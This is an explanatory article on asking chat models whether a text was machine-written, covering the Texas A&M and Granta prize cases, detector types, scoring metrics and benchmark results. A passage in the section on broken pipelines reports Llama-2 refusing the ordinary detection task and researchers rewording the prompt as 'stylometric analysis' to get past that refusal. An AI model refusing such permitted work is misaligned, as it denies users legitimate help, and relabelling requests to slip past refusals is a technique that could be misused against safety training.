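# Prompting chat models to detect machine-generated text and code, and why they long trailed trained detectors

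## What it means to ask a chat model who wrote a text

Machine-text detection means working out whether a person or a language model wrote a given passage or program. The most direct method is to paste the text into a general chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and ask who wrote it. Studies of older and smaller models, most of them from 2023 to 2025, found these answers much less accurate than those of classifiers trained for the job. By late 2026 the strongest closed models (those whose makers sell access but keep the weights private) nearly matched such classifiers on English prose, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues.

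People did not wait for the studies before they tried it, and two of the attempts became news.

### A classroom and a literary prize

In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce emailed his animal science class of graduating seniors to warn that they were in danger of failing. He had copied their essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, students whose work he flagged received a zero, and the whole class got a course grade of "X", for incomplete. Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) adds that he tested each paper twice and got a yes from ChatGPT for every one.

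Students responded with the timestamps in their Google Docs. A Reddit user tried the instructor's method on the instructor's own writing. Given part of the abstract of his doctoral dissertation on pig farming, ChatGPT replied that a language model could have generated it. Given his email to the class, it replied "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared", but added that it would have no record of helping anyone draft an email. One person's couple of chats can't give an error rate, but they show that a "yes" was little evidence of authorship, since ChatGPT gave one while saying it would have no record to support it.

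The class did not fail outright, although retellings often say it did. Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that no student failed or missed graduation over the matter, that it had cleared several students, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. Several others chose to write a new assignment, and the Post reported that their diplomas were on hold until they finished it. The instructor reversed his position within days, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). In August, Fortune (2023) reported that most of the class had been in the clear.

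The other case came three years later, with a better model and a more careful question. The literary magazine Granta had published the winners of the Commonwealth Foundation's annual short story prize on its website for more than ten years. In May 2026 readers alleged that AI had written the Caribbean regional winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), disclosed that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied at length that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also singled out a few passages, among them a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, as too oddly specific for a model to produce unprompted, and suggested that any human core of the story lay there. Rausing wrote that the critique might reflect AI bias, and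 that the truth might never come out.

The foundation, by contrast, kept AI tools out of its review, partly because uploading unpublished work raised questions of consent, its director-general explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026). Its staff interviewed the regional winners, examined their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and were satisfied that AI had not written the stories. Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Granta ended the partnership, saying it would no longer publish work over which it had no editorial control, though ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story* notes that the stories remain on its site.

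Desai and colleagues open their paper with this episode and argue that Granta "was not naive, but just a few months early", because models released later in the year do so well on benchmarks. That is a fair point about the method, but high accuracy over thousands of texts cannot settle who wrote a particular one. The people who examined the drafts sided with Nazir, as Desai and colleagues also record. If the foundation is right, Claude's answer was a false accusation, and so was the result from Pangram, a commercial detector that reportedly flagged the story as 100% AI-generated, according to ITWeb Africa.

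### No memory to consult

Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) called Granta's check a case of "himself to himself", a line borrowed from the calypso singer the Mighty Spoiler. The joke relies on the natural-seeming assumption that a machine asked about machine writing is giving evidence about itself. The Texas instructor made the same assumption in earnest. So did an assistant professor at the University of San Francisco, who told colleagues that they need only ask ChatGPT "Did you write this?" and later blogged about the absurd number of false positives. The blogger n8programs retells her story in *AI Has an Eye for AI* and calls the inference reasonable for a layperson, since human authors recognise their own work.

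A chat model can't look up whether it wrote a text, because its replies depend on its weights, which are a fixed set of numbers, and on the text in the current conversation. When a student has ChatGPT write an essay, the weights don't change, and nothing of the essay remains in the model after the conversation closes. If a teacher pastes the essay into a new conversation the next day, the model processes it like any other text. The company may keep the student's conversation on its servers, and some chat products save notes from a user's chats for use in that user's later chats, but neither lets the model search what it wrote for other people.

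The one exception to the rule that a text carries no proof of its origin is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a developer builds into a model's output, as Google does with SynthID Text. Readers won't notice the pattern, but software can test for it. This helps only if the text came from a system with watermarking switched on and the model answering the question has the checking software attached. Even then, users can easily misread the result. When asked about an image that carries Google's watermark, Google's Gemini replies that Google AI generated or edited most or all of the image, without mentioning the watermark check. As n8programs observes, this leaves the impression that Gemini worked it out by looking.

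Memory and watermarks aside, a chat model can only judge a text by its style and content. Style includes sentence rhythm, stock phrases and overly even structure. Content includes whether the details are the sort a model would invent, and sometimes circumstantial evidence. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 occasionally argued that a text must be human because a date in it fell before language models existed. A critic who suspects a ghostwriter works the same way, and may be good or bad at it.

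This is why the wording of the question matters less than it seems to. The model has the same evidence whether it is asked about its own past ("Did you write this?") or about the kind of text it is reading ("Is this AI-generated?"). But a wrong "yes" to the first question sounds like the model admitting it wrote the text.

OpenAI's guidance long conflated ChatGPT's lack of a record of what it had written with the accuracy of its answers about authorship. Until at least mid-2026, OpenAI warned on its help page *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* that ChatGPT had no "knowledge" of what it had generated and that its answers to such questions were "random". The lack of a record is a permanent feature of how the model works, but randomness is a testable claim about accuracy that may be true of one model and false of the next. It was close to the truth for GPT-4, which n8programs found right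 on 52 of 100 passages, half of them human-written, but it is hard to reconcile with the results of late 2026. By November, OpenAI had replaced the page with *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, where it said, more defensibly, that ChatGPT "can't reliably determine" authorship.

"Who wrote this?" also has more than one meaning. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose, because one can come from a person and the other from a model. Claude's reply to Granta was a mixed verdict of this sort, which a single label of "human" or "AI" could not have expressed.

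### Three kinds of detector

Asking a chat model is one of three common approaches to the problem, and they need quite different things from whoever uses them.

A *prompted detector* is a general chat model that is asked in a prompt to judge whether a human or a machine wrote a text, with no training for that task. Anyone with access to a chatbot can use one. Unlike most other detectors, it can also give reasons for its verdict, as Claude did for Granta.

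A *trained detector*, such as Pangram, is a classifier fitted on texts labelled human or machine. Researchers usually use a *fine-tuned encoder*. They take a small pretrained model that reads a whole text at once, such as RoBERTa for prose or CodeBERT for programs, and continue its training on the labelled texts. The classifier outputs a score but no explanation. Its weak point is the training set. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *DetectGPT* that such classifiers tend to overfit to the topics they were trained on and need retraining for each newly released generator. OpenAI's advice page for teachers, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, says that a detector the company tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated.

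A *likelihood-based detector* scores a text by how probable a language model finds its words. Every language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text that a model writes tends to consist of words that it rates as probable. So the simplest version averages the logarithm of the probability over all the words in the passage and flags any passage whose average is above a threshold. (Perplexity, a term common in this literature, is the same quantity turned upside down: it measures how surprising the text is, word by word, so machine text tends to have low perplexity.)

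DetectGPT is a cleverer version. Mitchell and colleagues start from the idea that a passage from a model sits near a local peak of that model's probabilities, so that almost any small rewording makes it less probable. Rewording a human passage may push the probability either way. To use this, they blank out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone and have a second model, T5, fill the gaps, and they repeat this to get up to 100 slightly different versions. They then compute

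d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the original passage, x′ runs over the reworded versions, and p is the probability under the model they suspect of writing it. A large positive d suggests that the model did write it. They divide d by the spread of the reworded scores, which improves the results a little, and compare the outcome with a threshold.

In this procedure, the software calculates a score from the model's probabilities without asking the model anything. This requires access to the probabilities, which most commercial interfaces offered in early 2023 but ChatGPT did not. When researchers cannot get the suspected model's probabilities, they can score the text with a different model, with some loss of accuracy.

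Likelihood-based detection and asking a chat model are often confused because both are called "zero-shot". Mitchell and colleagues use the word for likelihood-based detection because the detector needs no human or machine samples to learn from. In work on chat models, the word describes the prompt. *Zero-shot prompting* gives only instructions, and *few-shot prompting* adds some labelled examples. So when one paper reports that a "zero-shot detector" works very well and another reports that one fails, the first may be testing DetectGPT, which uses probabilities, and the second GPT-4 answering a question. The quickest way to tell which sense a paper means is to check whether the method uses a written prompt.

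### Reading the scores

Papers compare detectors using a few measures, and a useless detector can look respectable on some of them. Most papers treat "machine-written" as the positive class, the one to detect. *Precision* is then the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and *recall* is the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. The *F1* score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. *Macro-F1* averages two F1 scores, one with machine text as the positive class and one with human text. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts flagged as machine-written.

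*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from scores instead of labels. It is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier likelihood-based method.

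On a test set of 100 human and 100 machine texts, a detector that calls everything machine-written flags all 200 texts, 100 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.5. It misses no machine text, so its recall is 1. Its F1 on the machine class is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. It labels no text human, so its F1 on the human class is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.33. Every text has the same score, so all 10,000 pairs of one human and one machine text are ties, and AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this detector with a coin flip and two invented detectors that have some skill, using each detector's label as its score to calculate AUROC.

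| Detector | Machine texts flagged (of 100) | Human texts flagged (of 100) | F1, machine class | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip, on average | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eager | 96 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cautious | 60 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

F1 on the machine class hides answer bias, the tendency to give one label whatever the text. A detector that flags every text gets a higher F1 than one that flips a coin. Its score rises as the share of machine texts grows, reaching 0.86 with 150 machine and 50 human texts. If Rolling Stone's account is right, ChatGPT showed this bias in the Texas classroom. A method that accuses everyone also catches every student who did cheat, so it can look better than it is to someone who hears only the confessions.

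Macro-F1 exposes that failure, because the empty human class lowers the average. But it doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly false accusations or missed machine text. The eager detector beats the cautious one on all three summary scores in the table, yet it wrongly flags 30 human writers, while the cautious one wrongly flags two. For a teacher or a prize jury, that difference probably matters more than everything else in the row, and only the false-positive rate shows it. On its own, though, the false-positive rate is just as easy to game, since a detector that never flags anything has a perfect one.

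AUROC can also hide a badly placed cut-off. A detector that gives every machine text a score of 0.9 and every human text 0.8 ranks them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it still labels every human text as machine-written. AUROC measures whether a good cut-off exists, but the user has to find it.

For this reason, careful studies fix the false-positive rate first and then report recall at that rate. Desai and colleagues, for instance, report recall at a false-positive rate of 1% on English human text. This requires a graded score, so that a researcher can set the threshold that gives the chosen rate, and a chat model's plain "yes" or "no" does not provide one.

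## How a prompt is turned into a score

A teacher who pastes an essay into ChatGPT can read the reply and judge for themselves, but a researcher testing the same model on a thousand essays needs software to read the replies. Preferably, each essay also gets a score on a scale rather than a yes or no.

Every prompted detector has an instruction, the passage, a requested answer format, and a parser, which is a program that reads the reply. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares prompted detectors with most other kinds and prints the prompts it used. The simplest prompt tells Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download), to detect AI-generated text and answer with one word. It then asks "Was this text generated by an AI language model?", gives the passage between triple quotation marks, repeats that the answer must be yes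 or no, and ends with the word "Answer:". The quotation marks separate the passage from the instructions, which matters when the passage contains questions of its own. Ending with "Answer:" makes it likely that the model will write its verdict next.

The parser then looks for "yes" or "no" in the reply. If the model writes that it is hard to tell, the parser finds nothing, and the researcher has to decide how to score the missing answer. Desai and colleagues dropped 454 documents from their corpus of about 37,000 because at least one of ten models had failed to answer them. In the same paper, they counted errors and unreadable replies as wrong on a smaller sample of 860. With so few missing answers the choice hardly matters, but a weak model that answers only the easy texts would look much better if the unanswered ones were dropped.

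### Four kinds of answer

The simplest format is the *one-word label*. It works with any chat product, but it gives each detector only one catch rate and one false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is too high, the researcher can only reword the prompt, which may not lower it. The label can also change from one run to the next, because chat models normally pick each word partly at random. Researchers usually reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero.

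*Token probabilities* give a graded score from the same prompt. A language model's probabilities for the next word start out as raw numbers, called logits, one for each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. With an open-weight model, researchers can stop at the point where the answer should begin and read the logits of "yes" and "no" without letting the model write anything. Baidya and colleagues take the highest logit among the single-token spellings of each word and apply a softmax, which turns the two numbers into shares that add up to 1:

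score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the two logits. The score depends only on the gap between them. Equal logits give 0.5, a lead of 1 for "yes" gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. As one of several corrections for answer bias, the team instead asks some models whether a human wrote the text and uses the share of "no" as the score.

Unlike likelihood-based detection, this method uses the probability of the answer and not that of the passage's words.

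The softmax uses only the two tokens it compares. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, "no" 10%, and "I", the start of an apology, most of the rest. The score is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, although the model would probably have declined to answer. The method therefore always returns a score, but it hides refusals.

In the third format, the model *writes a number*. The simplest version asks for a percentage. Baidya and colleagues instead give a rubric to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that they query through its API. The model scores the passage from 0 (strongly human) to 10 (strongly AI) on seven items: formulaic hedging, completeness, personal voice, uniform vocabulary, neat structure, fit to the apparent question, and stock giveaways such as a tidy closing line. It then multiplies the average by 10 to give a final score out of 100. They argue that training on human feedback makes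 chat models reluctant to state probabilities, and that asking for seven separate scores gets around this. They don't compare the rubric with a plain request for a percentage, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Rubrics are easy to write badly. The item for personal voice lists "opinions, errors, tangents, emotional register", which are all signs of a human writer, but it uses a scale where 10 means AI. A model that reads the item as asking how much personal voice the text has will score it backwards. In the prompt for another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the team worded the item as a lack of personal opinions, which removes the ambiguity. The team's reasoning prompt for Llama-3.1-8B lists ten items but then asks for the average of "7 scores".

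The last format, often called chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to analyse the passage in writing, then give its verdict on a final line in a fixed form, which the parser reads. This could help because the analysis becomes input for the verdict. It could also hurt, because a poor observation early in the analysis can skew the verdict, and a longer reply gives the parser more chances to fail.

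For the open-weight models, Baidya and colleagues blend this format with token probabilities. The model reasons and states its confidence from 0 to 10. The software rescales that to between 0 and 1 and computes

score = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × token score

If the stated confidence falls in a middle band (0.40 to 0.60 for Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model), the software discards it and uses the token score alone. A "reasoning" score from this benchmark may therefore depend little on the model's reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, the token score alone determined the result for 34 of the 60 texts.

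### The texts in the benchmark

Baidya and colleagues test all this on two English question-and-answer collections. The Human ChatGPT Comparison corpus (HC3) pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. After removing duplicates, the team had 23,363 pairs on everyday explanations, finance, medicine, general knowledge and computer science. The ELI5 collection is named after "explain like I'm five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It contained only human answers, so the team had Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, answer 15,000 of the questions.

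They then treat each answer as a separate text and don't show the detector the question. This is close to real use, where a detector usually has no information about how a passage was written.

The team also matches the texts by length, pairing each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Language models tend to write longer answers than people do, so a detector could otherwise score well by counting words, but fail when someone asked the model for a short answer. After matching, the team splits each collection 80/20 for training and testing, which leaves 9,242 test texts in HC3 and 5,716 in ELI5.

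The trained detectors are tested on the full test sets. The prompted models are tested on far fewer texts because generating replies is slow. Models with up to 8 billion parameters get 500 texts per collection, larger models and GPT-4o-mini get 200, and models that have to reason in writing get 30 to 70. The team also ran all but the two smallest open-weight models in a compressed form, with each weight stored in 4 bits, which can reduce quality somewhat.

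Two features of the texts limit what the results can show. Baidya and colleagues describe HC3 as formal and varied, but 16,153 of its pairs, or 69%, come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the collections differ mainly in which model generated the answers. The team also capped Mistral's answers at 150 tokens, roughly 110 words, so an answer that reached the cap may stop mid-sentence. If the team left such endings in, they are a clue unrelated to style. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on ELI5 than on HC3. The team attributes this to stronger stylistic markers in Mistral's writing, but cut-off endings could have contributed.

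### What the answer format changed

The table gives the AUROC of the five models that the team tested both with and without written reasoning. "Direct" means token probabilities for the first four models and the rubric for GPT-4o-mini. With the rubric, GPT-4o-mini wrote seven scores, and in the reasoning format it also had to write a sentence of evidence for each.

| Model | HC3, direct | HC3, reasoning | ELI5, direct | ELI5, reasoning | Texts per collection, direct / reasoning |
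|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.639 | 0.664 | 0.781 | 500 / 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.751 | 0.599 | 500 / 70 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.812 | 0.878 | 0.810 | 0.898 | 200 / 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.669 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.800 | 200 / 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.806 | 0.909 | 0.774 | 200 / 50 |

GPT-4o-mini with the rubric did best of the direct formats, scoring 0.847 on HC3 and 0.909 on ELI5. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a rubric works better than token probabilities, but they never tested both on the same model. They compare GPT-4o-mini using the rubric with Llama-2-13B using token probabilities, so the difference could come from the format, the model or both. The rubric prompt also gives the model a hint about HC3. It warns that AI text is common, even "short conversational-looking text from older models like ChatGPT-3.5", and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the machine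 half of HC3.

Reasoning raised AUROC in four of the ten comparisons and lowered it in six. For GPT-4o-mini, it lowered both scores, to 0.806 and 0.774. The gains are sometimes large but not consistent, although they also write that reasoning brings "the largest and most consistent gains" if implemented correctly.

Llama-2-13B gives the strongest evidence that reasoning helps, and its AUROC of 0.898 on ELI5 is the benchmark's highest for an open-weight model. But that score comes from only 30 texts. If half of them were human, AUROC is computed from 15 × 15 = 225 human-machine pairs, and each machine text appears in 15 of them. Moving one machine text from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by 15/225, or 0.067, as much as Llama-2-13B gained from reasoning on HC3.

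The standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC leads to the same conclusion. With 15 texts in each class, the standard error is about 0.066 at an AUROC of 0.878 and 0.060 at 0.898, so the 95% intervals start at about 0.75 and 0.78 and extend to nearly 1. The direct scores, from 200 texts, have standard errors of about 0.03. The gain on HC3 is therefore smaller than its standard error, and the gain on ELI5 is about 1.3 times its standard error. The losses for GPT-4o-mini are hardly more certain, since 50 texts give a standard error of 0.06 to 0.07. Its drop on HC3 could easily be due to chance, but its drop of 0.135 on ELI5 is nearly twice its standard error and is probably real.

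These runs seem too small to rank the formats. The team also tried putting labelled examples in the prompt, which lowered the larger models' scores more clearly and on more texts.

### Broken pipelines that look like weak models

Some low scores for prompted detectors come from faulty software. When Baidya and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-14B to reason before its verdict, the parser returned "unknown" for 86.7% to 90% of the texts, leaving three or four verdicts out of 30.

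They traced this to two mistakes. Software that processes several texts at once fills up the shorter ones with a padding token. Theirs used the same token that marks the end of a reply, so the model often stopped too early. They had also capped replies at 350 tokens, too few for seven scored items and a conclusion. They gave the padding its own token, raised the cap to 500 and added an instruction always to finish the analysis and give a verdict. The repaired pipeline reached 0.662 on HC3 and 0.800 on ELI5. These middling scores measure the model's performance, unlike the earlier ones, which mostly reflected the cap and the padding.

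Refusals also cause blanks. According to Baidya and colleagues, Llama-2's safety training leads it to decline requests for "AI detection", so they call the task "stylometric analysis" (the statistical study of writing style) and address the model as a linguistics researcher. For Qwen2.5-14B, they call it "authorship attribution". The task is the same, and the prompts still define one of the answers as "written by an AI".

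Without such repairs, a study can report a poor score for a model that gave few usable answers. Readers of a paper on prompted detectors therefore need to know what share of replies the parser could not read and what the researchers did with them.

### Giving the model an expert's notes

A prompt can also tell the model what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) made the most careful attempt of the GPT-4o period in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They hired people to label 300 English nonfiction articles as human or AI and to explain each decision. Five of them, all frequent users of chat models for writing, were very accurate, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article.

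Russell and colleagues paid each of these experts $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, and organised the lists by hand into a guidebook. It covers features such as vocabulary, grammar, tone, introductions and conclusions, with examples of how AI and human writing differ. They then had GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, judge articles with and without the guidebook in the prompt, and with and without written reasoning.

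The articles came in five batches, each with 30 human and 30 AI articles. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. The third batch used paraphrased GPT-4o articles. o1-pro, a stronger version of o1, wrote the AI articles in the fourth and fifth batches. For the fifth, the researchers "humanized" the articles by prompting the model to avoid sounding like AI. The table gives totals for all five batches.

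| Prompt | GPT-4o: AI articles caught (of 150) | GPT-4o: human articles flagged (of 150) | o1: AI articles caught (of 150) | o1: human articles flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 107 | 10 | 95 | 8 |
| Reasoning | 63 | 3 | 81 | 6 |
| Guidebook | 114 | 13 | 70 | 0 |
| Reasoning and guidebook | 117 | 15 | 68 | 0 |

GPT-4o did best with both additions, catching 78% of the AI articles, but the guidebook bought less than this suggests. Compared with the plain question, GPT-4o caught ten more AI articles and wrongly flagged five more human ones. Much of the change is a greater readiness to answer "AI". In o1, the same guidebook had the opposite effect: it stopped flagging human articles altogether and caught 25 fewer AI ones. (Russell and colleagues report that o1 did best with reasoning and no guidebook, at 54%, but by their own batch results it caught 63% with the plain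 question.)

Reasoning alone made both models more cautious about labeling text as AI-generated. GPT-4o caught 44 fewer AI articles and wrongly flagged seven fewer human ones. Because the researchers had only labels and not graded scores, they couldn't check whether reasoning had made the model worse at telling the articles apart or had only moved its cut-off. They suggest using token probabilities instead for open models, since they regard those of closed models as inaccessible.

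Every version of the prompt missed most of the humanized articles. GPT-4o caught one of the 30 with the guidebook and two without it, while o1 caught six with the plain question and none with the guidebook. The test was harsh because Russell and colleagues had based the humanizing prompt on the same guidebook, telling o1-pro to leave out the clues that a reader following it would look for.

Yet the experts' majority vote caught all 30. The experts noticed, for instance, that the humanized articles gave people titles such as "Dr." far more often than human journalists do. They could find new clues when the old ones disappeared, but giving the models the guidebook did not give them this ability.

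### Observations before the verdict

By 2026, the same idea of making the model lay out its evidence first gave a more useful result, though on a slightly different question. Desai and colleagues ask for a numbered list of observations, each giving the feature, whether it points to a human or an AI, how strongly, a quotation from the passage and the reason it matters. The model then weighs the evidence in prose, names the deciding factor, and finally estimates the share that AI produced, from 0 to 1. The parser counts 0.5 or more as AI. The model does all this twice in one reply, once for the ideas and once for the prose.

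They developed this prompt in four steps, which they tested on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from September 2026, with about 5,500 documents. The table gives overall accuracy on each question. For the question about ideas, it also gives accuracy on the hardest documents, those in which an AI had written up a person's ideas.

| Prompt | Who wrote the prose? | Who had the ideas? | Ideas, when AI wrote up a person's ideas |
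|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 88.3% | 85.0% | 64.2% |
| Definitions added | 88.8% | 92.0% | 84.2% |
| Structured observations added | 88.5% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Prose and ideas in one reply | 89.8% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

Adding definitions to the prompt raised accuracy by 20 points. This makes sense because, without definitions, a model shown a text that an AI wrote from a person's ideas may well use the prose to judge both who wrote it and who supplied the ideas. Asking the model to list its observations then raised accuracy on the hardest documents from 84.2% to 94.8%.

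On the prose, which is what most people mean by "did AI write this?", the observations made almost no difference (88.8% before, 88.5% after). Going from the barest prompt to the most elaborate gained only 1.5 points. One likely reason is that GPT-6.1 Sol already reasons privately before it replies, so telling it to reason in the reply adds little unless that changes what it attends to. When Russell and colleagues told GPT-4o and o1 to reason, both became worse at catching AI articles, though only o1 reasons privately. For recent models, careful prompting seems to matter most when the question is ambiguous.

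The list gives the user something to check, but it is not a record of how the model reached its verdict. Desai and colleagues compared the explanations that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave for the same 2,854 documents. The two models agreed on who wrote the prose in 97% of cases but gave partly different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.76 for the evidence they listed and 0.63 for the points they called decisive.

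### What a stated percentage means

An answer such as "92% likely to be AI" seems to offer the graded score that a label lacks. In *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, written after the Granta affair, Kucharski asked a chat model for such probabilities. He had GPT-5.5 write ten very short stories, with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and added ten of his own, mostly unpublished so that the model being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was unlikely to have seen them in training. He asked Claude five times per story for the probability that it was AI-generated, and took the median.

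Claude classified all 20 stories correctly, but it repeatedly gave the AI stories scores of 85% and 92%. Kucharski suspects that the model makes a judgement first and then adds the sort of number people attach to judgements. His results fit that explanation, but 20 stories are too few to prove it.

A detector's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often texts are machine-written, so that about 85% of the texts scored at 85% are. Scores that cluster on a few values are unlikely to be calibrated, so an 85% from a chat model does not mean there is a 15% chance that the student wrote the text.

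Clustered scores also make thresholds coarse. If a detector gives 92% to one human text in 200 and 85% to another six, with the rest far below, a cut-off just above 85% flags 0.5% of human texts and a cut-off at 85% flags 3.5%. No cut-off gives a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging several runs or several rubric items helps because it produces more distinct scores.

A badly calibrated score can still rank texts well, and a good ranking is all a threshold needs. The shares that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for Desai and colleagues are an example. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model flagged 0.1% of English human texts and caught 93.0% of AI prose. Lowering the cut-off to allow up to 1% false positives raised the catch to 96.1%, so the shares below 0.5 held usable information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, needed a higher cut-off instead. At 0.5 it flagged 2.15% of human texts and caught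 82.7% of AI prose, and reducing false positives to 1% lowered the catch to 62.0%.

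## Models that give almost every text the same label

A badly placed cut-off does the most damage when a model is so biased towards one answer that it gives nearly every text the same label. Many early prompted detectors behaved this way, and Desai and colleagues name that behaviour as one reason researchers dismissed the method. They cite an experiment from Bhattacharjee and Liu's *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2023), one of the first systematic tests of whether ChatGPT could recognise machine text.

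### Opposite errors on the same articles

Bhattacharjee and Liu took their texts from TuringBench, a public collection of news-style articles produced by 19 text generators or written by humans for CNN and The Washington Post. All the generators are older than ChatGPT, and all but GPT-3 are small by today's standards, with at most 1.6 billion parameters. They tested GPT-3.5, which they call ChatGPT, on about 2,000 articles, and GPT-4 on only 500 because of its usage limits.

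The prompt was a single line, "Is the following generated by an AI or written by a human:", followed by the article. The researchers had first tried a more careful version that listed three permitted answers, including "unsure". GPT-3.5 often ignored this format, and it mislabelled texts that it got right with the simpler question. So the researchers let the models answer freely and sorted the replies into human, AI and unclear.

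GPT-3.5 caught fewer than half of the articles from most of the generators. It did well only on a few old ones, catching about 90% of the articles from GPT-1 and about 75% of those from models such as XLM and Transformer-XL. It wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human articles. Within the GPT and GROVER families, it missed articles from larger models more often. GPT-3 was the exception, which Bhattacharjee and Liu attributed to a fault in the data, because even a trained classifier gave odd results on the GPT-3 articles.

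GPT-4 made the opposite error. It caught 97% to 100% of the machine-written articles, whichever model had written them, but it also flagged over 95% of the human ones. It hardly ever gave an unclear answer. F1 on the machine class would have overstated its performance, as it does for any detector that flags everything.

They then had GPT-3.5 write news articles for real headlines and asked both models to classify them. GPT-3.5 recognised two of its 2,000 articles as machine-written, labelled more than half human, and gave unclear answers for the rest. GPT-4 recognised about 38%.

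Bhattacharjee and Liu conclude that GPT-3.5 is the more reliable of the two. They suggest using it to identify human texts, as an indirect way of detecting machine text, and speculate that it recognizes human writing well because people wrote most of its training data. But a model that tends to answer "human" will label human texts correctly whether or not it can recognize them. Its "human" label is also weak evidence, since it gave that label to more than half of the articles it had generated itself.

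*MAGE* (2023), a benchmark with human texts from ten datasets and machine texts from 27 models, found the same preference. ChatGPT labelled 96.98% of the human texts correctly but only 12.03% of the machine texts, an average of 54.5%. Linguistics students who did the same task got 61.02% and 47.98%, with the same average. But ChatGPT's rare "AI" answers were better evidence of machine text than the students' were, because it flagged machine texts about four times as often as human ones (12.03% against 3.02%), while the students flagged them only about 1.2 times as often.

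### The noise explanation

GPT-4 labelled almost all the human-written news articles in TuringBench as AI, but it did not do this with all human writing. When Bhattacharjee and Liu gave it New York Times articles, IMDb film reviews and tweets, it labelled almost all of the articles and reviews correctly and did very well on the tweets. Something about the TuringBench articles must therefore have triggered the "AI" answer, and it can't be the genre, because the New York Times articles are news too.

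The human articles in TuringBench contain extra characters, probably left over from collection, and the study suggests that these led GPT-4 to label the articles as machine-generated. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly by cleaning the articles and prompting GPT-4 again.

If they are right, the 97% to 100% catch rate is also doubtful. TuringBench's machine articles may have had similar defects, and GPT-4 may have flagged those instead of the writing. Its catch rate fell to 38% on the articles by GPT-3.5, which hadn't been scraped. But those articles were also much better written than the output of a 2019 model, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

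On the cleaner texts, GPT-4 showed some skill, flagging 38% of ChatGPT's news articles and almost none of the New York Times's. It also favoured the label "human" on these texts, the reverse of its behaviour on TuringBench. An answer bias measured on one dataset may therefore not hold on another, even with the same model and prompt.

Bhattacharjee and Liu also suggest that GPT-4 was getting worse over time, citing a study by other researchers of changes between versions of OpenAI's models. Their own experiment used only one version of GPT-4, so it can't show a change. A general decline would also be hard to reconcile with GPT-4's near-perfect results on two of the four sources of human text.

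### A shift and a collapse

Answer bias is not peculiar to detection. *Beyond Performance* (2024) measured it in ten language models on 279 classification tasks, under the name "label bias", and called it a major problem. To see what it does to a detector, recall that a score based on token probabilities depends only on the gap between the logits of the two answers. Suppose the prompt asks whether an AI wrote the text, so that "yes" means AI. The gap can then be split into two parts:

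z_yes − z_no = e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the part that depends on the passage x, and b is the model's bias toward one answer regardless of the passage. This bias comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

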